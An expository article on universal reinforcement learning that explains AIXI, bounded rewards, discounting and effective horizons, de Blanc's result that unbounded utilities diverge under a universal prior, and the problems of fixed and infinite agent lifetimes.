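# Bounded rewards, finite horizons and near-harmonic discounting in universal reinforcement learning

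## Agents, rewards and discounts

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Universal reinforcement learning is the mathematical study of agents that learn in this way to act well in an environment they know almost nothing about in advance. Its only assumption about the environment is that some computer program could generate it. The field's central model is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI chooses the way of acting with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments.

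That average covers infinitely many environments and a future that may have no end. Such sums can be infinite or undefined, and then there is no ranking. Theorists avoid this by bounding the reward of any single step and adding either a last step or a discount, a sequence of weights that shrink over time. These restrictions affect behaviour, because an agent whose weights shrink quickly will neglect the distant future.

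### The interaction cycle

At time step k, the agent picks an action a_k, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation o_k and a reward r_k. Step k+1 then begins. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Nonzero rewards can be rare. For example, a chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step.

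The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment is a rule, possibly random, that maps the history and the latest action to the next percept. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept. "Expected reward" means the average reward over histories, weighted by these probabilities.

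Rewards are a practical way to convey a goal to a machine that may not understand commands. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare this with intelligence tests for animals, in which an experimenter cannot explain the goal to a rat and so guides it with food. They concede that rewards make it hard to separate finding out what the task is from solving it.

### The universal prior and AIXI

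Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that an agent that knows its environment, with finitely many actions, percepts and time steps, can compute its best behaviour by comparing all possible ones. An agent that does not know its environment needs a belief distribution over the candidate environments, which for a universal agent are all the computable ones.

The usual distribution uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program prints it. A typical string of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. Changing the universal computer changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No algorithm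 computes K for every x.

Ray Solomonoff turned this into a theory of prediction in the 1960s. If fair coin flips fill the universal computer's input tape, a particular program of n bits appears with probability 2^(-n), so short programs are much more likely than long ones. The same idea gives a universal prior over environments, in which an environment ν has weight 2^(-K(ν)). Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, traces the construction to two old maxims. Every computable environment gets a positive weight because Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and shorter programs get larger weights because Ockham preferred the simplest hypothesis. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities in the weighted total can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is called the semimeasure loss.

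AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward under this prior. At the start of its life, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ_ν 2^(-K(ν)) · V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the reward to expect from π if ν is the true environment. After that, Bayes' rule revises the weights: AIXI multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability that this environment gave to the percepts so far. Take two candidates with absurdly short programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their prior weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one. If the simpler environment gave the observed percepts a probability of 1/16 and the more complex one predicted them with certainty, the products are 1/128 and 1/32, and the ratio is now one to four. AIXI needs no separate learning procedure beyond this reweighting.

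AIXI chooses an action by reasoning backwards from the end of the planning period. At the last step it takes, for each possible history, the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier it averages these maximum values over the percepts that might arrive and again takes the best action, and so on back to the present. Hutter's one-line formula for AIXI therefore alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts.

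The model is still a common reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the agent that maximises expected cumulative reward over all computable environments. It treats the incomputability of AIXI, and of the intelligence measure based on it, as the main difficulty. The problem here is different, because an incomputable expectation can still be well defined. If the expectation is infinite or undefined, the agent has nothing to maximise, however much computing power it has.

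### Discounts, values and horizons

Hutter's formula adds up unweighted rewards to a last step m. Later work mostly uses a more general scheme, in which a discount assigns a weight γ_k ≥ 0 to the reward of each time step k, counted from the agent's first step. The tail sum is the weight that remains from step k on:

Γ_k = γ_k + γ_(k+1) + γ_(k+2) + ...

A discount is summable if this total is finite. The value at step k is the expected weighted sum of the coming rewards, divided by the remaining weight:

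V_k = (1/Γ_k) · E[γ_k r_k + γ_(k+1) r_(k+1) + ...].

The division puts values on the same scale as rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does V_k, and a constant reward of 1 has the value 1 under any discount. A fixed lifetime of m steps is a special case, with weights of 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards, so the same definition covers agents with finite and infinite lifetimes. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) also takes advantage of this. Leike sets the value to 0 once no weight remains.

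A short example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that an agent lives for three steps and receives the rewards 1, 0, 1.

| | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight Γ_1 | 3 | 7/8 |
| Weighted reward sum | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 = 5/8 |
| V_1 | 2/3 | 5/7 |
| V_2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| V_3 | 1 | 1 |

The halving weights give a slightly higher V_1 because one of the two rewards comes at the first step. If the rewards arrive in the order 0, 1, 1 instead, equal weights still give 2/3, but halving weights give only 3/7. The table also illustrates the Bellman equation, the recursion behind most proofs in the field. For a known reward sequence, it is V_k = (γ_k r_k + Γ_(k+1) V_(k+1)) / Γ_k, a weighted mean of the present reward and the value one step later. With halving weights, V_1 is (1/2 · 1 + 3/8 · 1/3) divided by 7/8, which is again 5/7.

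The average value is the mean of the rewards over the first m steps, here 2/3. For an agent with no last step, one would like to use the limit of this average as m grows, but *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes two problems with this. First, the limit ignores any finite stretch at the beginning, so an agent may waste its first million steps without lowering its value. Second, the limit may not exist. If rewards of 1 and 0 alternate in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3.

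The effective horizon measures how far ahead a discount makes an agent look. Hutter defines it as the smallest number of steps h for which Γ_(k+h) is at most half of Γ_k. At step 1 of the example, it is 2 for equal weights and 1 for halving weights. For the geometric discount γ_k = 0.95^k, it is 14 at every age, because the next 14 steps always hold just over half of the remaining weight. For the quadratic discount γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), the tail sum Γ_k is exactly 1/k, so the effective horizon at step k is k. An agent 100 steps old therefore looks about 100 steps ahead.

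The choice of one half is a convention. Leike, and more recently *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), let the fraction vary and count the steps until only a share ε of the weight remains. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores everything beyond this point misjudges the value of any policy by at most ε. This error can be large when ε is one half, so the effective horizon is a time scale rather than a hard limit on planning.

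### Three meanings of "well defined"

We can ask whether a value is well defined for one history, for the average over all histories, or for the comparison of all policies. Authors do not always distinguish these questions, and a condition that settles one may not settle another.

The weighted reward sum of a single history may not converge. Without a discount, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 1/2 at every step both sum to infinity, so we cannot use the sums to rank the first higher. A summable discount fixes this if rewards are bounded, because the sum cannot exceed the bound times Γ_1. The sum is still infinite if rewards grow as fast as the weights shrink. For example, weights of 2^(-k) and rewards of 2^k make every term equal to 1.

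The expected total reward can diverge even when every history has a finite total. Suppose a belief distribution assigns probability 2^(-n) to environment n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and environment n gives a reward of 2^n at the first step and nothing afterwards. The total reward is finite in every environment, but the expected reward is 1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 + 1/8 · 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which diverges. Discounting over time does not help, because all the reward comes at the first step. The example is artificial, but divergence theorems establish this kind of failure for universal priors when rewards are unbounded.

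A best policy may not exist even when every policy has a finite expected reward sum. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions, "wait" and "take". If the agent first takes at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and all other rewards are zero. Rewards are not discounted, and every reward sum lies between 0 and 1. Taking later always yields more, for example 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Policies can therefore have values arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches 1. An agent that always prefers to wait one more step never takes and receives nothing.

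A discount gives the agent a reason to stop waiting. With weights 0.9^t, taking the reward at step t contributes 0.9^t · (1 − 1/t) to the sum. This is 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so step 4 is the best time to take it.

The general result needs three conditions: bounded rewards, a summable discount, and finite sets of actions and percepts. Under these conditions, Leike notes, every environment has a deterministic optimal policy. To prove this, take a sequence of deterministic policies whose values approach the least upper bound. Since actions and percepts are finite, there are only finitely many ways to behave during the first m steps, so infinitely many policies in the sequence must agree on those steps. Repeating this for larger and larger m gives a limit policy that, for any m, agrees with policies arbitrarily late in the sequence on the first m steps. Two policies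 that agree before step m can differ in their value at step 1 by at most Γ_m/Γ_1, which goes to zero as m grows because the discount is summable. The limit policy therefore attains the least upper bound. This last step fails in the undiscounted waiting example, where the policies "take at step t" have "wait forever" as their limit, and the value drops from nearly 1 to 0.

Summability is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not always necessary. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that optimal policies exist under the weaker assumption that the expected value still to come fades to zero over time. A summable discount meets this assumption in every environment with bounded rewards. Without summability, the assumption holds only if the environment's expected rewards themselves die away. This excludes even an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every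 step, which is a serious restriction for an agent meant to handle all computable environments.

### What a universal agent cannot assume

Much of reinforcement learning can treat discounts less carefully because it studies more restricted environments. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the latest observation, or state, contains everything relevant to what happens next. Analysts usually also assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. A process is ergodic if the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows.

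These assumptions support strong guarantees. Leike cites a result by Auer and colleagues that limits a learning algorithm's regret, the reward it loses compared with the optimal policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after t steps is at most d · S · √(A·t), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the average number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. Since the bound grows more slowly than t, the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

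The formula is uninformative in a universal setting. The only state sure to contain everything relevant is the whole history, so *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) assigns values to histories instead of states. Because histories keep getting longer, none occurs twice and S has no limit. Methods that learn by visiting each state many times no longer work. A single irreversible action also makes d infinite. Leike contrasts Atari games, where a player who loses starts again, with a robot that drives off a cliff, and Hutter's 2006 paper gives the example of losing an arm.

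In an ergodic Markov decision process, the long-run average reward exists, and so does the limit of the geometrically discounted value as γ approaches 1, so a theorist can postpone or avoid choosing a time scale. Hutter observes that outside this class both limits may fail to exist, so neither can serve as a general definition of value. A universal agent needs weights that give every policy a value in every computable environment, including environments with traps or with rewards that never settle into a pattern.

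## Why unbounded rewards have no expected value under a universal prior

A discount limits the weight of later steps, but not the reward of any single step. If rewards have no upper limit, a universal prior includes environments that give enormous rewards in one step, and their probabilities do not fall fast enough for the expected reward to converge. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007; later copy dated 2018) that the expected reward then does not exist for any action the agent has not yet tried.

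### One action and one outcome

De Blanc considers an agent whose environment is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent enters one number and gets another back. It has tried finitely many inputs and is now considering a new input k. A utility function U assigns each possible output a number for how good it is. A reward is the special case in which the agent can read this utility off the output.

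The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the earlier results and gives an output for every input. The expected utility of entering k is a sum over all hypotheses f,

EU(k) = Σ_f p(f) · U(f(k)),

where p(f) is the probability of f.

The theorem needs one assumption about the prior and one about the utility U. If all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, some computable function of n must give a positive lower bound on the prior probability of the hypothesis computed by program n. The prior itself need not be computable. The universal prior meets this condition because the binary digits of n and a marker for their end take at most 2 log₂ n + c bits, for some constant c, so the hypothesis computed by program n has a weight of at least 2^(-c)/n². The absolute value of U must be bounded below by some unbounded computable function. Any unbounded computable utility meets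 this condition, because its absolute value is such a function.

Suppose the prior is universal and the utility is U(y) = y. For each n, consider the hypothesis "every new input returns 2^n". Its description is little longer than that of n itself, so its probability is at least some constant divided by n². Leaving out the constant, it contributes at least 2^n/n² to the expected utility, which is about 10 for n = 10, 2,600 for n = 20 and 1.2 million for n = 30. These terms keep growing, so the expected utility sum diverges.

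De Blanc's proof also covers priors that fall far more steeply than 1/n² and utilities that grow extremely slowly. To do this, it uses a function B that grows faster than any computable function. B(x) is the largest output that any of the programs 0 to x produces on input k, ignoring programs that never halt. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which are the largest outputs of any halting program of a given size.

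For every computable function f, B(x) exceeds f(x) for infinitely many x. If this happened for only finitely many x, adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is always greater than B. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own number, so some program p outputs F(p) on every input. But B(p) is the largest output among programs 0 to p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being always greater than B.

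The next step turns large outputs into hypotheses with high utility. For each j, some program u ≤ j outputs B(j) on input k. De Blanc uses this program to build a hypothesis that returns the known results on the inputs the agent has tried. On any other input, the hypothesis runs u on k to get B(j), then tries the outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value, and returns that output. The search always ends because the utility is unbounded, and the program uses the computable lower bound on U to determine when to stop.

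A computer can carry out this construction for any program number, so the lower bound on the new hypothesis's probability is a computable function of u. Let q(j) be the largest reciprocal of these lower bounds for the programs 0 to j, rounded up. Since q is computable, B(j) ≥ q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j,

|U| ≥ B(j) ≥ q(j) ≥ 1/p,

where U is the utility under the new hypothesis and p is its probability. The product p · |U| is therefore at least 1. Infinitely many different hypotheses must be involved, because B(j) grows without limit while each hypothesis has only one utility at k. A series can converge only if its terms shrink to zero, and this one has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more.

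If a utility function is bounded, the sum converges, since it cannot exceed the bound times the total probability. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded. The proof applies to any new input the agent considers. If utilities are unbounded but never negative, every untried input therefore has infinite expected utility, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

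If utilities can be positive or negative without limit, the sum that defines expected utility may have no value at all, not even an infinite one. A comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post in favour of bounded utility, illustrates this with the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − .... Pairing the terms from the first one on gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., but setting the first term aside and pairing the rest gives −1 − 1 − 1 − .... Hypotheses have no natural order, so the agent has no basis for choosing one grouping over the other.

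### Repeated interaction

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2018; first appeared in 2009) shows that experience does not remove the extreme hypotheses, even though a universal agent acts many times and learns in between. In the paper's model, the environment returns a percept after every action, and utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of percepts.

No program can read an infinite sequence to the end, so de Blanc uses a condition on finite beginnings. A utility is computably unbounded from above if a program can certify, for some beginnings, a lower bound on the utility of every continuation, and these bounds can be arbitrarily high. Total reward has this property if rewards are never negative and have no upper limit, because the sum so far is a lower bound on the final total.

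The proof again pairs B with a search. To find a beginning that guarantees any given utility, a computer can run the certifying program on all beginnings in parallel. De Blanc then constructs an environment that plays back this beginning and afterwards repeats one fixed percept for ever. Because these environments ignore the agent's actions, their enormous terms appear in the expected utility of every policy.

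The result depends on the direction in which the utility is unbounded:

| Utility is computably unbounded | Expected utility of every policy |
|---|---|
| from above | +∞ or undefined |
| from below | −∞ or undefined |
| in both directions | undefined |

Learning does not remove the problem. If an environment predicted all percepts so far with certainty, Bayes' rule divides its prior probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability cannot fall. An agent that has received a million small rewards therefore still gives positive weight to environments that give a million small rewards and then a gigantic one. The problem persists as long as utility remains unbounded among the sequences that begin with what the agent has already seen.

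### A finite lifetime, a discount and a bound

The first agent in de Blanc's 2007 theorem lives for only one step, the shortest possible lifetime, and its expected utility still diverges. A finite lifetime limits how many rewards the agent receives, but not how large they are.

A summable discount does not help either, however steep, because the designer fixes γ_k in advance and the reward at step k is unbounded across environments.

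The upper limit on rewards can rise over time, but the products of each step's weight and largest possible reward must have a finite sum. For example, if the reward at step k is at most 2^k, weights of 4^(-k) keep the weighted total at or below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Most work on universal agents more simply uses the same limit at every step and relies on the discount to keep the total finite.

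Bounded rewards alone do not guarantee a finite expected value. If the weights on the time steps sum to infinity, the environment that always gives reward 1 makes every policy's expected value infinite, so all policies tie. Excluding environments that give rewards forever would not help an undiscounted agent. Let environment n give reward 1 at each of the first 2^n steps and nothing afterwards. The total reward in each environment is finite, but the prior weights fall no faster than a constant times 1/n², so the expected total again has terms of at least a constant times 2^n/n² and diverges. Many small rewards thus have the same effect as a few large ones. Average reward avoids this by dividing by the number of steps before taking the limit, but that limit may not exist.

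Bounded rewards and a summable discount together guarantee a finite expected value. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted sum from step k on lies between 0 and Γ_k in every history. Averaging over the histories of each environment, and then over environments whose weights add up to at most 1, keeps the result within these limits. If Γ_k is positive, dividing by it gives a value between 0 and 1. Because no term is negative, the order of summation does not matter, and probability missing from a semimeasure can only lower the sum toward 0.

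### De Blanc's ways out

De Blanc suggests four changes that would restore convergence or at least block his proof. The first is to let utility depend on something other than percepts. He regards the assumption that it depends only on percepts as perhaps the most questionable in his paper, since people care about their family and friends and not only about their perceptions of them. Without this assumption, convergence depends on the particular utility function, and he thinks his argument may extend to some of these cases too. An agent that maximises reward cannot make this change, because its reward is part of its percept.

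Another possibility is an uncomputable utility, such as De Blanc's example of the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence. This utility is unbounded but, according to him, has a finite expectation under any policy. This holds for the sample prior in his paper, which weights program number i in proportion to 2^(-i). The complexity of program i grows only like the logarithm of i, so the weighted sum converges.

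The example fails for the prior 2^(-K). More than half of all strings of m bits have a complexity of at least m − 1, because there are too few shorter programs to produce even half of the strings. Each of these complex strings has a weight of at least a constant divided by 2^m · m². Together they contribute at least a constant times 1/m to the expected complexity, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... diverges. An environment can print any of these strings and then zeros forever, so the same calculation applies to percept sequences. In any case, an uncomputable utility is of little use to an agent that reads its reward from a percept, since reading a number is a computation.

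One could also change the prior, making extreme outcomes improbable enough that unbounded utility has a finite expectation. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives an example in which each planet is worth one unit of utility and the universe has exactly n planets with probability 2^(-n). The utility has no upper limit, but its expectation is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ... = 2. The post's author replies that a universal prior of this sort would have to penalise big things and large numbers, which seems very strange.

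One such penalty divides each environment's weight by 1 + M, where M is the highest expected reward that any policy can obtain in that environment. Each environment then contributes less than its original weight to the expected reward, so the sum converges, and every environment with a finite M keeps a positive probability. De Blanc's theorem does not apply because M can outgrow every computable function, which leaves no computable lower bound on the probabilities. The drawback is that the agent's beliefs then depend on the size of the possible rewards, for reasons unrelated to evidence or simplicity. If two environments are equally simple, but M is 1 in the first and a million in the second, the second starts out about 500,000 times less probable.

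Leaving environments out of the prior altogether is more drastic. Their probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes, so the agent is no longer universal. De Blanc concludes that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

### The St. Petersburg game

The divergent sum resembles the one in the St. Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands tails, and wins 2^n units if this takes n tosses. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expectation, which is therefore infinite.

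Diminishing returns can make the expected utility of the original game finite. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the prize, the expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ... = 2. But if the prizes are 2^(2^n), the logarithm is 2^n and the expected utility is infinite again. Prizes with this effect can be chosen for any unbounded utility function, and the search in de Blanc's proof is a general way of finding them.

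Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg game, arguing that anyone who offers it must be lying because nobody has an indefinitely large bank. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, replies that the player needs no guarantee of payment. The probability of payment can fall as the prize rises, and the expectation still diverges if that probability falls slowly enough, as it does under a universal prior. A commenter on Paul Christiano's forum post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* describes a program that picks a target utility at random and then searches for an outcome at least that good. Every universal prior gives such a program a reasonable probability. A universal agent with an unbounded utility therefore always believes that it might be in a St. Petersburg game, even if nobody has offered it one.

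Perhaps the agent needs a better rule for comparing infinite gambles. Simply giving them all the value ∞ is not enough, as Goodsell points out, because a St. Petersburg game that pays one extra unit in every case is clearly better than the ordinary one. Christiano shows that finer comparisons also run into trouble. He assumes no utility numbers at all, only a relation "better than" between lotteries, and proves that it cannot have all of these properties:

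- If A is better than B, then B is not better than A.
- Starting from a baseline outcome X_0, there is an endless series of outcomes X_1, X_2, X_4, X_8 and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. For example, an even chance of X_2 or X_0 is better than X_1 for certain.
- If we replace every part of a lottery with something better, the whole lottery improves, even if it has infinitely many parts.

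The proof starts with a lottery L that gives X_0 with probability 1/2, X_1 with probability 1/4, X_2 with probability 1/8, and so on. It then replaces X_0 with an even chance of X_0 or X_1, X_1 with an even chance of X_0 or X_2, X_2 with an even chance of X_0 or X_3, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than L. But the new lottery also gives X_0 with probability 1/2, X_1 with probability 1/4 (half of the original 1/2), X_2 with probability 1/8 (half of the original 1/4), and so on. These are the same probabilities as in L, so L would have to be better than itself. Allowing infinitely large utilities does not avoid the contradiction, because the proof never assigns numbers to utilities.

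Several commenters object that Christiano assumes preferences over all infinite lotteries, when someone who considers extreme outcomes sufficiently improbable might never face a lottery like L. Christiano answers that the expectation under his own beliefs about possible worlds seems to diverge in the same way, at least for quantities such as the number of happy people. That is debatable for a person, but de Blanc's theorem shows that a universal agent's prior is itself an infinite lottery with a divergent expectation.

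*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes how such preferences can lead to bad choices. Lin values money linearly and holds a ticket to a St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 and a ticket to a separate St. Petersburg game in exchange for hers. Travelling to make the trade costs $50, so the offer looks good and Lin sets out. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own unresolved ticket is worth more to her than any finite amount, so she refuses to trade and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she would certainly have been better off staying at home.

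Lin violates the principle that if one option is at least as good as another in each of a list of possible cases, even an infinite list, then it is at least as good overall. Russell and Isaacs call this the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Decision theorists usually accept it for finite lists, because people who violate it can choose strategies that are sure to turn out worse, or pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that these reasons are just as strong for infinite lists.

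They do not conclude that all utilities must be bounded real numbers. Someone may prefer any chance of visiting an aquarium, however small, to a certain visit to a park. We can represent this preference by giving each option a pair of bounded numbers and comparing the second numbers only if the first are equal. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves a general version in which utilities are possibly infinite sequences of bounded numbers, compared like words in a dictionary. A standard reinforcement learning agent's reward is a single real number, so the principle does require it to be bounded.

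### The dispute over bounded utility

Bounding utility also has unwelcome consequences, and Russell and Isaacs admit that they are unsure what to think. They find nothing irrational in a Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for a chance of a longer life, however small the chance, if the extension were long enough. His utility must be unbounded if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar.

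Goodsell gives an example with larger stakes. Suppose that utility depends on the number of happy lives and has an upper limit, and that n happy lives already bring it very close to that limit. A fair coin decides whether the world contains one person or 100n people. In the large world, all but n people will die painlessly as babies unless someone intervenes. We can choose either to give the one person a chocolate bar if the world is small or to save the other 99n people if it is large. A bounded utility favours the chocolate, because the additional lives add almost nothing so close to the limit. Goodsell considers this ridiculous. Unbounded utility doesn't require value to grow linearly with the number of happy lives, since a utility that grows only with the square root of that number is also unbounded.

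Several theorists have tried to allow unbounded utility. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) removes the boundedness restriction from classical foundations of expected utility, so that they cover normal distributions and others with a finite mean. Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* (2024) argues that unbounded utility is compatible with a desirable decision theory. However, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that once a St. Petersburg gamble has an infinite value, coherent preferences cannot be indifferent between some gambles with identical probabilities and prizes.

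These theories make it hard to maintain that unbounded utility is irrational in itself, but they do not give AIXI a value to maximise. Wakker's extension requires distributions with a finite mean, and no unbounded computable utility has one under the universal prior. A theory that ranks gambles that lack finite expectations would replace AIXI's decision rule and would still violate one of Christiano's properties.

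*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends a bound on utility with an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee. McGee constructs an infinite series of bets that are each favourable to an agent with unbounded utility, but the agent is certain to lose if it takes them all. He concedes that nobody can place infinitely many bets, but he would find it surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices. The post also argues from introspection that further improvements to an imagined utopia seem to add less and less. A commenter replies that someone near maximum utility would care less and less about anything new, and calls the end state "utility death".

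Suppose a designer wants an agent to save lives and sets the reward for saving x lives at x/(1+x), which stays below 1. Saving nine lives earns 0.9. A 90 per cent chance of saving any number of lives is worth less than 0.9, so the agent prefers saving nine lives for certain to a 90 per cent chance of saving a billion. Every other bounded reward that rises with the number of lives leads to a similar preference, though the number of lives at which it appears depends on the formula.

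Extreme hypotheses can still dominate the expectation when rewards are bounded. If we cap the St. Petersburg prizes at 2^20, about a million, the expected prize is 21. The first 19 prizes contribute 1 each, and all the capped prizes together contribute 2. But if the prizes and cap stay the same and the probabilities fall like 1/n², as the lower bound for the universal prior does, about 94 per cent of the expected prize comes from cases that pay the maximum. If the cap lies far above the rewards that an agent usually receives, simple but far-fetched environments can therefore still determine what the agent does.

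McGee's best-known objection to bounded utility is that a bound would require us, from some future date on, to value a thousand years of bliss less than a Snickers bar today. For an agent with bounded rewards, every summable discount has an even stronger consequence. The tail sum Γ_k goes to zero, so for any positive reward now, there is a point after which the entire remaining future counts for less. With the geometric discount 0.95^k, a reward of 0.01 at the present step outweighs receiving the maximum reward at every step from 149 steps ahead onwards. With a summable discount that falls more slowly, this point comes later but still exists.

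## The case for a fixed lifetime, and what happens when it is made infinite

The simplest way to keep the total reward finite is to give the agent a last step m, known in advance, and add up its rewards without discounting. Hutter first defined AIXI this way. But designers seldom know how long an agent will run, and the obvious ways of removing m either make the agent put off its reward forever or leave its values undefined.

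### A known last step

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the total over m steps is at most m in every environment, and so is its expectation under the universal prior. The designer does not have to decide how much less a reward is worth tomorrow than today. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games in which each step is one move and only a win earns a reward. An agent that maximises the sum over a long life tries to win as many games as it can, whereas one that maximises only its next reward plays very badly because most moves earn nothing.

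A best policy exists because there are finitely many policies. Suppose there are two actions, two percepts and three steps. A deterministic policy specifies one action for the first step, one for each percept that may follow, and one for each of the four possible pairs of percepts after that. These seven choices between two actions give 2^7 = 128 policies, and at least one of them has the highest expected reward. With ten steps there are 2^1023 policies, which is still a finite number, so a best one still exists.

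A fixed lifetime also makes the agent time-consistent. At any step, the total is the sum of the rewards already received, which the agent can no longer change, and the rewards still to come before m. A plan that maximised the total at the start therefore still maximises the remaining rewards. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) adopts a fixed lifetime for this reason, and accepts that the agent does not care what happens after step m.

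Leike and Hutter found that a fixed lifetime also has a computational advantage, although this depends on how value is defined. For a given lifetime m, the optimal policy is a finite table, so some program prints it, even if nobody knows which. It is harder to write a single program that finds a nearly optimal policy for any m it is given. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that a program can do this in the limit, meaning that it keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on a correct one, but cannot detect when it has done so. With an infinite lifetime and discounting, no program can do this for some universal computers under Hutter's original definition of value, which counts only histories in which the environment never stops producing percepts. The advantage of the fixed lifetime disappears if each reward counts as soon as it arrives.

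### An unknown lifetime

Hutter notes that how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it performs. The lifetime m then depends partly on the agent's behaviour, so the designer cannot treat it as a given. If the chosen m is too small, the agent keeps running after step m, when every policy has the same value and it has no reason to prefer one action to another. If m is too large, the agent may postpone rewards and be shut down before it receives them.

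Lattimore and Hutter add that a fixed lifetime makes asymptotic analysis impossible. If an agent stops at step m, a theorist cannot ask whether it eventually learns to act well.

Some tasks have no natural m but still end. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes indefinite-horizon problems, in which an agent acts until it reaches a goal. The agent receives a positive reward only at the goal and may receive a penalty for each action. If it can reach the goal with certainty, the total reward is well defined without a discount or a fixed number of steps. A universal agent cannot rely on this, since many computable environments have no goal at which the rewards stop.

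### Letting the lifetime grow

Hutter shows that finding the best policy for each m and then letting m go to infinity can fail as a way to avoid choosing m. His example is a version of the waiting example above, in which an agent receives a reward of (k−1)/k once, at the step k when it first switches to a different action.

With a lifetime of m steps, the best policy is to switch at step m. As m grows, these policies approach never switching, which is the worst policy. The example also shows the problem with setting m too large, because an agent that expects to live for 1,000 steps will have earned nothing if its owner shuts it down at step 999.

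In Hutter's second example, an agent that works for n days in a row can then take up to n² days of holiday. A day of work earns a reward of 0 and a day of holiday earns 1. With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent does best to work for the first 10 days and rest for the remaining 100. Alternating between two days of work and four days of holiday would give it only 72 days of holiday, about two thirds of its lifetime. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the agent should work for the first 100 days, and as the lifetime m goes to infinity, it never stops working.

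The agent in this example knows exactly how its environment works, so better learning would not help. In the passage, headed "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter expects that AIXI would discover the rule after some exploration and then probably fail in the same way.

A huge but finite m keeps the agent's value well defined, but does not stop the agent from waiting too long. Hutter considers whether the exact value of m might matter little as long as it is large and simple to describe, and suggests 2^(2^16), a number with 19,729 digits. In the first example, an agent with this lifetime would wait until its last step. Even if it had run at a million steps per second since the Big Bang, it would have taken fewer than 10^24 steps, so in practice it would earn nothing.

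### A window that moves with the agent

An agent could instead plan a fixed number of steps ahead and move this window forward as it ages. With a window of two steps, Hutter's agent compares switching now with switching at the next step:

| Present step | Reward for switching now | Reward for switching next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 10/11 |

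At every step the agent plans to switch at the next one, so it never switches and receives nothing. An agent with a fixed lifetime of two steps switches at step 2 and earns 1/2.

A longer window does not help. With a window of 1,000 steps, the agent always plans to switch 999 steps later. Even a window that grows with age fails, because the agent always prefers to switch at the window's last step, which is still ahead. A one-step window does better. If the agent waits at step 1, where both actions earn nothing, it takes the 1/2 at step 2.

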